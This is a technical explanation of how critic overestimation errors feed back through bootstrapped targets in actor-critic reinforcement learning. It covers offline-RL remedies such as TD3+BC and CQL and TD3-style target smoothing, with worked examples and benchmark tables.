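In the examples so far, the critic stayed fixed while the actor learned to maximize its estimates. In real training, the critic also depends on the actor, because each bootstrapped target contains the critic's estimate at the action the actor would take next. When the critic overrates an action and the actor shifts toward it, the overestimate enters the critic's own training targets.

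1. The critic overrates an action $a'$ in some state $s'$.
2. The actor follows the action-gradient to $a'$.
3. The algorithm draws a stored transition $(s,a,r,s')$ and computes the target $r + \gamma Q_w(s',a')$. The reward and the next state are real, but the target is too high.
4. The critic raises its estimate for $a$ in the preceding state $s$ to match the target.
5. The action $a$ now looks better than it is. The actor moves towards it, and transitions that lead to $s$ get inflated targets in turn.

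Fujimoto and colleagues point out that underestimates don't spread this way. The actor avoids an underrated action, so its value seldom appears in a target. This is why they prefer a critic that underestimates values to one that overestimates them.

### How errors add up over time

Let $\delta_t$ be the critic's temporal-difference error at time $t$. Rearranging its definition gives

$$Q_w(s_t,a_t) = r_t - \delta_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,Q_w(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),$$

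where $a_{t+1}$ is the actor's action. The same equation holds one step later, so it can replace the last term, which leaves a new last term with the factor $\gamma^2$. After $n$ substitutions the factor is $\gamma^n$, and the term vanishes as $n$ grows, provided the estimates stay bounded. What remains is an identity from the TD3 paper:

$$Q_w(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\,(r_i - \delta_i)\Big).$$

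The critic's estimate equals the expected sum of discounted rewards minus the expected sum of discounted temporal-difference errors. This is the formula from Brandfonbrener and colleagues given earlier, with $\varepsilon = -\delta$. Both sums run along the actor's future path, but each training update reduces the error only on a small batch of stored transitions.

The total error depends on the signs of the individual errors. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an estimate that is too high by 1 relative to its target at every step ends up too high by 100. If the errors were instead independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1, most of them would cancel, and the total would have a standard deviation of only about 7. An actor that seeks out overrated actions gives the errors the same sign, so they add up instead of canceling.

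### A bump that data never correct

The one-state problem becomes a loop if every action leads back to the same state. The reward is $1 - a^2$ at each step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so the best actor stays at 0 and earns $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Suppose the data cover every action except those near 0.8. In each round of training, the critic fits its targets exactly where it has data, but generalization adds the same bump $b(a)$ as before. If $\mu$ is the actor's action, then

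$$Q_{k+1}(a) = 1 - a^2 + b(a) + 0.99\,Q_k(\mu).$$

The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the slopes. An actor in the bump's basin still climbs to 0.796. The reward there is 0.366 and the bump adds 0.997, so in each round the critic's estimate becomes 1.363 plus 0.99 times its previous value. If the estimate starts at zero, it reaches 68 after 69 rounds and passes 100, the most that any actor can earn, after 132. It settles at $1.363/0.01 \approx 136$, while the actor earns $0.366/0.01 \approx 37$.

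| Action | True value under this actor | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.3 | 136.0 |
| 0.5 | 37.0 | 135.7 |
| 0.796 | 36.6 | 136.3 |

The critic's estimate is now about 99 too high even at $a = 0$, where it has plenty of data. Its temporal-difference error there is zero, so more data at that action would not reveal the problem.

The inflated value can also cause a wrong choice in other states. Suppose an earlier state offers two actions, one that ends the episode with a reward of 120 and one that leads to the looping state with no immediate reward. The second action is worth at most 99, but its target is $0.99 \times 136.3 \approx 135$, so the agent chooses it over the reward of 120. This happens no matter how often both actions appear in the data.

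Now suppose the agent tries 0.796, records the reward of 0.366, and the critic's update removes the bump completely. After one round the estimate at 0.796 is 135.3, below the 136.0 at $a = 0$, and the actor can climb to the best action. The general level of the estimates takes longer to fall. Even if the actor goes straight to 0, the excess over 100 shrinks by only 1 per cent per round. The estimates still favour the loop at the earlier state for about 50 more rounds, and it takes about 360 rounds for the estimate to come within 1 of the correct value.

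A slowly moving target network wouldn't change where the estimate settles in this example. If $\tau = 0.005$ and the critic fits its targets immediately, the estimate would take about 14,000 updates to get halfway to 136.

The estimates in the example settle because the bump has a fixed height. If generalization instead inflated the estimate at the actor's action by a fixed fraction $f$ of the target, each round would multiply the previous estimate by $0.99(1+f)$. The estimates would grow without limit if $f$ exceeded about 1 per cent.

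### The target-network experiment

The Hopper-v1 experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues, mentioned earlier, tests the actor's part in this growth. It compared target network update rates of $\tau = 1$, 0.1 and 0.01, where $\tau = 1$ amounts to having no target networks. With a fixed policy, the estimates converged similarly at all three rates. With a policy that kept learning from the critic, they diverged when there were no target networks.

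With the fixed policy, the value estimates did not diverge even with fast-updating targets and bootstrapping, so those two together were not enough to cause divergence in this experiment. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that inaccurate values and poor policies make each other worse, so they update the actor less often than the critic.

The experiment doesn't show how the actor contributed. It may have been moving to overrated actions, as the loop requires, or it may have changed the critic's task faster than the critic could learn it. Testing an actor that changed equally fast without following this critic, such as one replayed from another run, would help distinguish these explanations. Convergence with a fixed policy also doesn't mean that the estimates were right. In the looping example, an actor fixed at 0.796 gives a stable but wrong estimate of 136.

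### Why fixed data make the loop worse

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't try the actions that its critic overrates. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term extrapolation error for the mistakes that arise when a policy chooses actions unlike those in its dataset. It gives three causes: the dataset may contain nothing similar to the actor's next action, it may contain too few samples to estimate how likely each next state is, or the loss may give most weight to actions that the actor rarely takes.

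In "Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration", Fujimoto et al. (2019) trained DDPG agents on Hopper-v1 with data from other DDPG agents. The first test used data from a million steps of training with heavy exploration noise, and the second used a million transitions from an expert. In the third, two agents trained side by side on the same buffer, but only one of them chose the actions that filled it. In all three tests, the agent that learned passively did much worse than the one that produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The agent trained on expert data soon stopped choosing the expert's actions and chose others whose values its critic had overestimated by extrapolation.

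The side-by-side test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. Their performance differed greatly in every trial, while the value estimates of the agent that collected the data stayed stable. That agent could also make mistakes, but it acted on them and recorded the results. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup note that overestimation can even help such an agent by leading it to explore unfamiliar actions.

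Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe how these errors spread. If $\zeta_k$ is the size of the critic's total error after round $k$ and $\delta_k$ is now the size of the new error made in fitting that round's targets, then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big(\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big).$$

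Training never directly reduces the Bellman error $\delta_k$ at actions outside the data, but the maximum over $a'$ includes those actions. "Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction" reports a test of SAC on expert data from HalfCheetah in which returns were negative while the critic's estimates were large and positive. A larger dataset didn't fix this, which rules out ordinary overfitting as the main explanation. More expert transitions add little information about what happens after a mistake.

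The kind of data mattered more than the amount. Ordinary actor-critic training often did well on data from a random policy, which covers all actions, and failed on near-optimal data. This result is expected if the main problem is the critic's errors on actions missing from the data, but hard to explain if the agent mainly needs good examples.

Both groups responded by restricting the policy. BCQ, by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, generates actions similar to those in the data, adjusts them slightly, and picks the one with the highest critic value. BEAR, by Kumar, Fu and colleagues, allows any action that is reasonably likely in the data. It doesn't require the policy to match how often each action occurs, because matching the frequencies in random data would produce a random policy. BEAR did better than BCQ on random and medium-quality data, but its performance still sometimes declined in long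 runs.

### What remains without bootstrapping

Offline agents can do poorly even when they are given good targets. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on Atari games with pairs of agents similar to DQN. The active agent played and learned, while the passive agent learned from the same batches in the same order but had no influence on the data. Passive agents generally did much worse. Computing the passive agent's targets from the active agent's networks stopped it from overestimating values relative to the active agent, but narrowed the gap in scores only slightly.

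In another test, Ostrovski and colleagues froze a trained agent and used it to generate data for an identical copy, which continued to learn. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games, although it had started from the same weights. It did just as badly when they trained it to predict observed returns, without bootstrapping. They conclude that the failure comes mainly from wrong extrapolation to actions that are rare in the data, and that bootstrapping amplifies it.

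The same is true of the looping example. Without bootstrapping, the actor at 0.796 still earns 0.37 per step instead of 1, and bootstrapping only raises the estimate from 1.36 to 136. Bootstrapping does make behaviour worse at earlier states, like the one that offered 120. But the Atari agents have no trained actor, so we can't tell from the experiments how much bootstrapping contributes to failures of DDPG or TD3.

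When the passive agent generated 10 to 20 per cent of its own training data, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50 per cent the gap disappeared.

In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) looked for the loop in the actor's behaviour. They trained three actors from the same starting weights and measured the share of their actions that fell outside a region meant to contain 95 per cent of an imitator's actions. The share was 6.8 per cent for an actor trained only to imitate the data, 16.8 per cent for one that maximized the critic's score with a penalty for leaving the data, and 31.3 per cent for one that imitated recorded actions but gave more weight to those the critic scored highly. The critic tended to give higher scores to actions outside the region. These results are good evidence that the critic draws the actor away from the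 data, but they don't show that the critic was wrong about those actions or that its errors then grew.

### Keeping the actor near the data

TD3+BC, from Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, interrupts the loop at the actor's update. BC stands for behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to copy recorded actions. The actor maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big(\lambda\, Q_w(s,\mu(s)) - \|\mu(s) - a\|^2\big),$$

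where the average runs over the dataset and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the critic. Targets then contain fewer unfamiliar actions, because the same actor supplies the next action in each target.

With the bumpy critic, a $\lambda$ small enough to keep the actor off the bump also prevents most of the improvement that the data would support. Suppose the recorded action is 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, an actor that starts there settles at 0.25, which raises the reward per step from 0.75 to 0.94, but an actor that starts at 0.7 still climbs the bump. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the penalty pulls that second actor back, but it settles at about 0.476 and gains only 0.02 in reward per step over the recorded action.

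Besides adding this penalty, Fujimoto and Gu changed TD3 only by rescaling the states. The resulting algorithm, TD3+BC, matched the best offline algorithms of the time on a standard set of control tasks in less than half the running time. It has since become a standard baseline, according to *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

All the offline algorithms that Fujimoto and Gu tested, including their own, still produced policies whose returns varied widely between episodes and between nearby points in training. The returns of TD3 trained online varied much less. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the offline policies generalize badly to states missing from the data, a problem that a penalty on actions doesn't directly address.

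### Lowering the critic at the actor's actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changes the critic instead. It adds a term to the critic's loss:

$$\alpha\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q_w(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\,Q_w(s,a)\Big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the actor, $\beta$ is the distribution of actions in the data, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. Reducing this term lowers the critic's value estimates for the actor's actions and raises them for actions in the data. Unlike ordinary training, it can therefore lower the estimate for an overrated action that the agent has never tried.

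The effect is easiest to see in a table with a separate entry for each action. If $y(a)$ is the ordinary target, setting the derivative of the full loss to zero gives

$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the data contain action A 90 per cent of the time and action B 10 per cent, while the actor always takes B. The penalty lowers the critic's estimate for B by $9\alpha$ and raises its estimate for A by $\alpha$. Averaged over the actor's choices, the penalty never raises the critic's estimate. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues use this to prove that, for a large enough $\alpha$, the critic's estimate of the actor's value is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. The estimate for a common action such as A can still be too high.

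The theorem assumes that every action has nonzero probability in the data. For an action that never occurs, $\beta(a)$ is zero and the formula has no finite value, so in a neural network the result depends on how the penalty generalizes. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues extend the bound to linear critics and, under a simplified theory of training, to neural networks.

The loop amplifies the penalty as well as the error. In the looping example, lowering the critic by 1 per round at the actor's action would almost exactly cancel the bump. If the actor stayed at that action, lowering the critic by 1.2 per round would bring the estimate down to about 16, which is 20 below the true value.

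Lin and colleagues found that too strong a penalty hurt performance on a simulated task with two cubes. The share of actions outside the imitator's region was lowest at $\alpha = 2$, but the success rate peaked at $\alpha = 10$ and fell at higher values. They think a very strong penalty compresses the critic's values so much that they no longer separate good actions from bad. Their method avoids this trade-off by not using the critic to train the actor.

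In its original tests, CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods, especially on data from a mixture of behaviours. The penalty may not account for all of this improvement, because Fujimoto and Gu found that CQL also changed the network architecture, first trained the actor by imitation, and chose among several sampled actions during evaluation. When they removed such changes, CQL's performance dropped sharply on many tasks.

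### Many updates per environment step

An online agent can face almost the same problem if it makes many updates for each new transition. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues tested an extreme case by collecting 1,000 random samples from a task with a simulated finger and training SAC on them for between 25,000 and 100,000 updates before any new data arrived. The critic's average value estimate for the recorded actions started at a reasonable level and then diverged. Agents that made more updates before receiving new data took longer to start learning, although earlier work had suggested that they could not recover at all.

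To test whether unfamiliar actions were responsible, Hussing and colleagues added a penalty like that of TD3+BC during the period without new data. The estimates still grew, but diverged much less, which supports the idea that the loop is part of the cause. The researchers attribute much of the remaining growth to the Adam optimizer, whose running averages of past gradients can keep pushing the estimates up. SAC already uses the lower of two critics' estimates, but this did not prevent the divergence.

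Divergence also occurred in ordinary training at 32 updates per step. On a humanoid running task, the critic's estimates diverged at unpredictable times and its loss became very large. These estimates were for recorded actions, which an overfitted critic would have predicted well, so at those times the critic was failing to fit even its training data.

Rescaling the critic's last hidden layer to length 1 stopped the divergence in the test with 1,000 samples. With one update per step, it also allowed SAC to learn to control a simulated dog, a task on which the standard version made almost no progress. Like layer normalization, rescaling limits how far an error can grow but doesn't stop the actor from choosing actions that the critic overrates.

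### When new data fail to correct the error

New data breaks the loop only if the agent takes the overrated action in the states where the critic overrates it. The actor trains on states from the whole replay buffer, including some that the agent no longer visits. In those states the actor may choose an overrated action that the agent never takes, and the targets for older transitions still use the critic's value for it.

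A useful transition may also have little influence at first. In the TD3 experiments, each batch held 100 transitions drawn at random from the agent's entire history. Once the buffer contains a million transitions, the algorithm draws any given one about once every 10,000 critic updates, during which it updates the actor 5,000 times. Repeated attempts at the same action add evidence, but the actor may move to another part of the same false peak before the critic learns from them.

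The critic can learn from a transition immediately and still keep most of its error. Its training target adds the observed reward to the critic's own estimate at the next state. If that estimate is inflated, the critic learns an inflated value even for an action the agent has just tried. The correction has to start where later estimates are accurate, such as at the end of an episode, and work backwards.

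Divergence can also damage the network. In some of Hussing and colleagues' runs, the critic's estimates dropped suddenly from very high to very low, and its hidden features lost much of their variety. New data sometimes restored that variety, but some agents remained stuck. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup add that a network may forget what it learned from earlier data, so extrapolation errors can return even after the agent has collected enough data.

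An agent that follows its critic tests the actions that the critic overrates but avoids those that the critic underrates. Correcting the underestimates therefore depends on exploration, as Ostrovski and colleagues note.

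## Smoothing the critic over nearby actions

A bootstrapped target includes the critic's estimate for the single action the actor would take next. If the critic has a narrow false peak at that action, the target includes the full error. Target policy smoothing, one of TD3's three changes to DDPG, replaces the single estimate with an average over nearby actions, which reduces the effect of a narrow error.

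### TD3's smoothed target

TD3 computes the target as

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{w_i'}\big(s',\, \mu_{\theta'}(s') + \epsilon\big), \qquad \epsilon = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,\, 0.2^2),\, -0.5,\, 0.5\big).$$

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, a tenth of the range when actions run from −1 to 1. Clipping the noise at ±0.5 keeps the noisy action close to the original, but changes only about one draw in 80. According to OpenAI's *Twin Delayed DDPG*, the algorithm adds noise to each dimension of the action and then clips the result to the valid range, so at the edge of the range noise can only move the action inwards.

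Each target uses a single draw of noise. The averaging happens over training, because the algorithm draws fresh noise each time it samples a transition, and the critic minimizes squared error by predicting the mean of its targets.

Fujimoto and colleagues base the method on the idea that similar actions should have similar values. They worry that a deterministic actor can overfit to narrow peaks in the critic's value estimates, and that a target computed at a single action is very sensitive to the critic's error there. They compare their method to SARSA, an older algorithm whose targets use the agent's actual next action, including any exploration. These targets give lower values to actions that work only when carried out exactly, so the resulting policies tend to be safer.

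The noise in the target is separate from the noise the agent uses to explore. In the TD3 experiments, the agent explored using noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and was tested without noise. The target noise was larger, so the critic learned the value of a noisier policy than the ones used for exploration and testing.

### Four uses of noise

Several procedures are called smoothing, and not all of them help an actor stuck on a false maximum. We can see the difference in the one-state problem with the bumpy critic, ignoring clipping for simplicity.

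Averaging a Gaussian bump of width 0.05 over noise of 0.2 spreads it out and lowers its height from 1 to

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.2^2}} \approx 0.24.$$

Averaging lowers the hill $1-a^2$ by $0.2^2 = 0.04$ everywhere. The averaged bump is never steeper than about 0.71, and the hill falls with a slope of 1.19 at that point, so the false maximum disappears, leaving only the maximum at about 0.001. Noise of about 0.15 would have been enough to remove the false maximum, but a bump as wide as the noise would have survived. The table shows how an actor at the false maximum, 0.796, behaves depending on where the noise enters.

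| Where the noise enters | What it changes directly | Actor at 0.796 |
|---|---|---|
| The next action in the critic's target | The values that earlier states receive | Stays there |
| The actor's objective | The direction of the actor's update | Moves to about 0 |
| The definition of the value function | What the critic learns and the actor climbs | Moves to about 0 if the critic fits the new function |
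| The action the agent takes | The data | Stays until new rewards lower the bump |

TD3 adds noise to the next action when computing the critic's target. This has no effect in a problem that ends after one action, because there is no next action. If an earlier state leads to this one, the noise reduces the value that the earlier state receives from about 1.36 to 0.57, which is much closer to the true 0.37. But the actor is still trained to maximize the unsmoothed critic, so the bump keeps its action at 0.796.

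*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the noise as making the critic learn a smoother surface around the actor's action. *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a local averaging operator that reduces "spiky curvature". These descriptions fit the value used in the target better than they fit the critic's own surface. The critic trains on stored actions and their recorded rewards, and nothing averages its output over those actions. Its surface may still become smoother indirectly, because the later values in its targets vary less.

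By contrast, averaging in the actor's objective leaves the critic's error in place but changes the slope the actor follows, which becomes about −1.57 at 0.796. The two-point estimates of oCPG, described earlier, work this way. SAC's actor also averages the critic over the actions it samples.

Of the four, only exploration noise provides new information about the environment. An agent that explores around 0.796 with noise of 0.1 receives rewards averaging about 0.36, and training the critic on them lowers the bump.

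The method of Lee and colleagues, described earlier, is instead meant to make actions change smoothly from one state to the next. It does this about as well as constraining the actor does.

### The feedback loop with smoothed targets

Target smoothing can greatly reduce the critic's overestimate when errors feed back into its targets. In the looping version of the one-state problem, the critic's estimate for an actor at 0.796 settled at about 136. With smoothed targets, each round adds 0.57 instead of 1.36 to the value passed on, and the estimate settles at about 58, much closer to the 37 that the actor earns.

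The target for entering the loop from the earlier state falls from about 135 to 56. This is less than the reward of 120 for ending the episode there, so the agent now correctly ends it. Target smoothing corrects this decision even though the actor inside the loop still chooses the action at the false maximum.

### What TD3's ablation found

Fujimoto and colleagues tested each part of TD3 by removing it, and by adding it alone to a base version of DDPG that used TD3's network architecture, settings and exploration. The table gives the average return over the last 10 evaluations, for 10 trials of 1 million steps each.

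| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| TD3 without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without the lower of two estimates | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Base version | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Base with target smoothing | 9,023 | 908 | 2,961 | 872 |
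| Base with delayed actor updates | 7,589 | 1,465 | 2,460 | 896 |
| Base with the lower of two estimates | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| Original DDPG | 3,163 | 1,732 | 1,521 | 816 |
| Double Q-learning variant | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN variant | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

The last two rows keep smoothing and delay but use older methods to reduce overestimation instead of taking the lower of two estimates. The double Q-learning variant trains two actors and two critics and computes each critic's target from the other critic. The double DQN variant uses the target critic to score the current actor's action.

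Removing smoothing lowered the average return on all four tasks, by 28 per cent on Hopper, 12 per cent on Walker2d, 6 per cent on HalfCheetah and less than 1 per cent on Ant. The ablation table has no error bars, but a separate table of each run's best results gives standard deviations for full TD3 of 859 on HalfCheetah, 115 on Hopper, 540 on Walker2d and 1,000 on Ant. If returns in the ablation varied by similar amounts, the drop on Hopper would be much larger than chance would be likely to produce. The drop would be about twice its standard error on Walker2d but only about 1.4 times on HalfCheetah, and the difference on Ant would be indistinguishable from noise. These comparisons are rough because final returns may vary more than best returns.

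Adding smoothing alone to the base version raised the average on three tasks but lowered it on Hopper, the task where removing smoothing from full TD3 hurt performance most. Its benefit on Hopper therefore seems to depend on the other two components. Fujimoto and colleagues say that adding a single component usually made no significant difference. The clear exception in their table is taking the lower of two estimates, which raised Ant's return from 564 to 3,819.

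These results suggest that target smoothing is a useful but secondary part of TD3. They don't show why it works, because the ablation measured returns, not the shape of the critic or the errors in its targets.

### Smoothed action values

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies*, developed a similar idea at the same time as TD3, but changed what the critic represents. Their agent draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma(s)$, and both are trainable. The smoothed value of an action $a$ is the expected return when the agent draws its first action from a distribution centred on $a$:

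$$\tilde{Q}^{\pi}(s,a) = \int \mathcal{N}\big(\tilde a \mid a, \Sigma(s)\big)\, Q^{\pi}(s,\tilde a)\, d\tilde a.$$

At $a = \mu(s)$ this is exactly the value of the policy in state $s$. The slope of $\tilde Q^{\pi}$ there gives the direction in which to move the mean. The second derivative gives the update for the covariance:

$$\frac{\partial \tilde Q^{\pi}}{\partial \Sigma} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 \tilde Q^{\pi}}{\partial a^2}.$$

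In the one-state problem, the smoothed value of the true hill is $1 - a^2 - \sigma^2$. Its derivative with respect to the variance $\sigma^2$ is −1, which is half its second derivative with respect to $a$. The policy therefore becomes less random where the smoothed value curves downwards, as it does near a peak, and more random where it curves upwards, as in a valley.

Smoothie, an algorithm by Nachum and colleagues, trains a single network to estimate $\tilde Q^{\pi}$, instead of training an ordinary critic and fitting a second network to its averages. The critic's update has three steps.

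1. The algorithm draws a stored transition $(s, \tilde a, r, s')$.
2. It draws a "phantom" action $a$ from a normal distribution centred on the stored action $\tilde a$.
3. It trains the critic's output at $(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma\, \tilde Q_{w'}(s', \mu_{\theta'}(s'))$.

The next action in the target needs no added noise, because $\tilde Q$ already averages over such noise. Unlike TD3's smoothing, the phantom actions also give the critic training targets at actions the agent never took. If the bump in the one-state problem came from a gap in the data around 0.8, rewards recorded at 0.7 and 0.9 would supply targets at 0.8 and help flatten the bump.

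An exact version would weight each transition by the inverse of the probability that the agent would choose the stored action when it acted. Nachum and colleagues omit these weights and assume that the stored actions are spread almost evenly. If they are not, the more common actions have too much influence on the average.

One experiment compared Smoothie with DDPG on a one-step problem whose reward had two peaks of different heights, with both policies starting on the lower one. DDPG explored widely enough for its critic to detect the higher peak, but it stayed near the lower one because the slope at its current action pointed away from the higher one. Smoothie followed the smoothed slope to the higher peak. Its noise shrank at first, grew as it crossed the region of upward curvature, then fell to almost nothing. Because the lower peak was a real local optimum of the reward, the experiment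 shows that smoothing can help an actor escape a local optimum, but not that the critic had an error to exploit.

Nachum and colleagues say smoothing can remove local minima but can't add any. For one-dimensional actions, as in their example, the same is true of maxima. With more dimensions, the claim can fail. If a narrow ridge leads from a low hill up to a higher one, an actor can climb along it, but smoothing lowers the ridge and can leave the low hill as a separate maximum.

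Smoothie did about as well as DDPG or better on simulated control tasks, with six runs per method and settings tuned for each task. On Hopper, its average reward was twice as high. These results can't be attributed to smoothing alone, because Smoothie also learns how much to explore and penalizes large policy changes. Removing that penalty clearly hurt performance on Hopper and Humanoid.

### Soft DPG

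*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* builds the noise into the Bellman equation in a different way. Its method, Soft DPG, keeps the first action exact and adds noise to every later one. If $w$ is standard normal noise, the operator that updates the critic is

$$(T_{\sigma}Q)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',w}\, Q\big(s', \mu(s') + \sigma w\big).$$

This update converges when repeated, as the ordinary Bellman update does, because averaging can't increase the largest difference between two functions. It converges to $Q_{\sigma}^{\mu}$, the value of a policy that adds noise to the actor's output.

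The paper describes TD3's smoothing as a heuristic and its own as consistent with a Bellman equation. As far as the critic is concerned, the difference is small. Apart from clipping and the second critic, TD3's target is the same, and Fujimoto and colleagues had already noted that their critic values a noisy policy. The real difference is in the actor, which in Soft DPG follows

$$\nabla_\theta J_\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{s,\tilde a}\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\,\big(\tilde a - \mu_\theta(s)\big)\, Q_\sigma^{\mu}(s,\tilde a)\Big), \qquad \tilde a = \mu_\theta(s) + \sigma w.$$

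The update moves the actor towards sampled actions in proportion to their values, without differentiating the critic. An appendix to the paper shows that this formula is also the ordinary policy gradient for a normally distributed policy with a fixed spread.

Two bounds limit how far the noise can shift the values. Let $m$ be the number of action dimensions, $V_{\max}$ the largest possible value, and $L_R$ and $L_P$ limits on how fast the reward and the next-state probabilities change with the action. Then, for every state and action,

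$$|V^{\mu} - V_{\sigma}^{\mu}| \le \frac{\sigma\sqrt m}{1-\gamma}\Big(L_R + \frac{\gamma}{2} L_P V_{\max}\Big), \qquad |Q^{\mu} - Q_{\sigma}^{\mu}| \le \frac{\gamma\sigma\sqrt m}{1-\gamma}\big(L_R + \gamma L_P V_{\max}\big).$$

In the looping problem without the bump, $L_R$ is 2 and $L_P$ is 0. At $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on $Q$ is 39.6, while the real difference for an actor at 0 is about 4. More importantly, both bounds assume that the reward changes gradually with the action. They do not apply to rewards that jump, which are the paper's main reason for introducing the method.

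The paper also proves that the slope of $Q_\sigma^{\mu}$ is at most $L_R + \gamma L_P V_{\max}$. But the proof doesn't use the noise, and the same limit holds for the ordinary value function, so the result doesn't show that smoothing makes the critic's target function any smoother.

### The narrow-reward problem

The paper's toy problem has a single state and rewards only actions close to 0.5. Each episode lasts a fixed number of steps, so the critic has to learn from bootstrapped targets. Soft DDPG, the deep-network version of Soft DPG, produced a critic with a clearer shape than DDPG's irregular one, and it matched the rewarded region better.

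Smoothing in the actor's objective helps here because it creates a slope where the true value is flat. Suppose the rewarded interval runs from 0.45 to 0.55. The true reward is flat around an actor at 0, but with noise of 0.2, the actor's chance of hitting the interval rises at a rate of about 0.11 per unit as it moves right.

The smoother shape of the learned critic is harder to explain. With only one state, the future value in the target is the same for every action, so smoothing it shifts the whole function up or down without changing its shape. The improvement must come from the training process, perhaps because averaged targets vary less or because the two actors collected different data. The paper shows the critics' surfaces for this problem but doesn't report how well the actors performed.

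### Benchmark results for Soft DDPG

The paper compares Soft DDPG with DDPG on seven simulated tasks, each with its ordinary reward and with a reward that changes in jumps. In HalfCheetah, for example, the reward that changes in jumps depends only on which of five speed bands the robot is in. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return over five runs.

| Task | DDPG, ordinary reward | Soft DDPG, ordinary reward | DDPG, stepped reward | Soft DDPG, stepped reward |
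|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,704 ± 697 | 3,742 ± 721 | 191 ± 60 | 272 ± 6 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,276 ± 658 | 189 ± 1,483 | 1,599 ± 350 | 1,698 ± 224 |
| Hopper | 1,244 ± 567 | 884 ± 144 | 15 ± 4 | 22 ± 9 |
| Walker2d | 2,218 ± 1,037 | 1,650 ± 382 | 13 ± 4 | 80 ± 47 |
| Humanoid | 2,496 ± 695 | 438 ± 3 | 580 ± 321 | 144 ± 15 |
| Inverted pendulum | 893 ± 82 | 858 ± 132 | 10,275 ± 54 | 10,383 ± 3 |
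| Inverted double pendulum | 280 ± 35 | 9,343 ± 22 | 14,679 ± 4,693 | 19,284 ± 58 |

With stepped rewards, Soft DDPG had the higher mean on six of the seven tasks, though the difference on HalfCheetah is well within the spread and both methods barely moved forward on Hopper. With ordinary rewards, it had the higher mean on only two tasks, Ant and the double pendulum. The researchers had used Ant to choose the amount of noise and the number of samples. On the double pendulum, DDPG's score of 280 looks too low, since Fujimoto and colleagues reported 8,370 for their tuned DDPG on an earlier version of the task. On LunarLander, one of four additional tasks, the mean return with ordinary rewards fell from 273 with DDPG to −788 with Soft DDPG.

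The paper attributes the losses on ordinary rewards to the bias that smoothing introduces, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In TD3's ablation, adding target noise of the same size to the base version of DDPG raised its average on HalfCheetah, even though the critic was then learning almost the same smoothed values. The actor's update is a more likely cause.

One problem with Soft DPG is that its update estimates are noisy. If the critic's value is 100 at every action, the correct update is zero, but with $\sigma = 0.2$ a single sample in Soft DPG's formula has a standard deviation of $100/0.2 = 500$ in each action dimension. Averaging 50 samples only reduces this to about 71. Subtracting the critic's value at the unperturbed action, as oCPG does, would remove this noise. The noise also grows as $\sigma$ shrinks, which may explain why performance on Ant collapsed at $\sigma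 = 0.001$. The paper attributes the collapse to the lack of smoothing, but without the noise, a method with so little smoothing should behave much like DDPG.

Clipping the sampled actions causes a second problem. When the actor's action is at its upper limit, no sample can lie above it. If the critic's value is again 100 everywhere, the published update pulls the actor inwards with an average strength of about 200, although no action is better than any other. This could hurt performance in tasks that reward extreme torques, but the paper doesn't test it.

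### When the narrow peak is real

Averaging treats real and false peaks alike. Suppose the bump in the one-state problem is part of the true value, so that the best action is 0.796 and is worth 1.36. An actor that maximizes the averaged critic still goes to about 0 and earns 1. An agent that can carry out its actions exactly would do better at the peak, but one that can't avoid action noise of 0.2 is better off near 0, where it would average 0.96 instead of 0.57.

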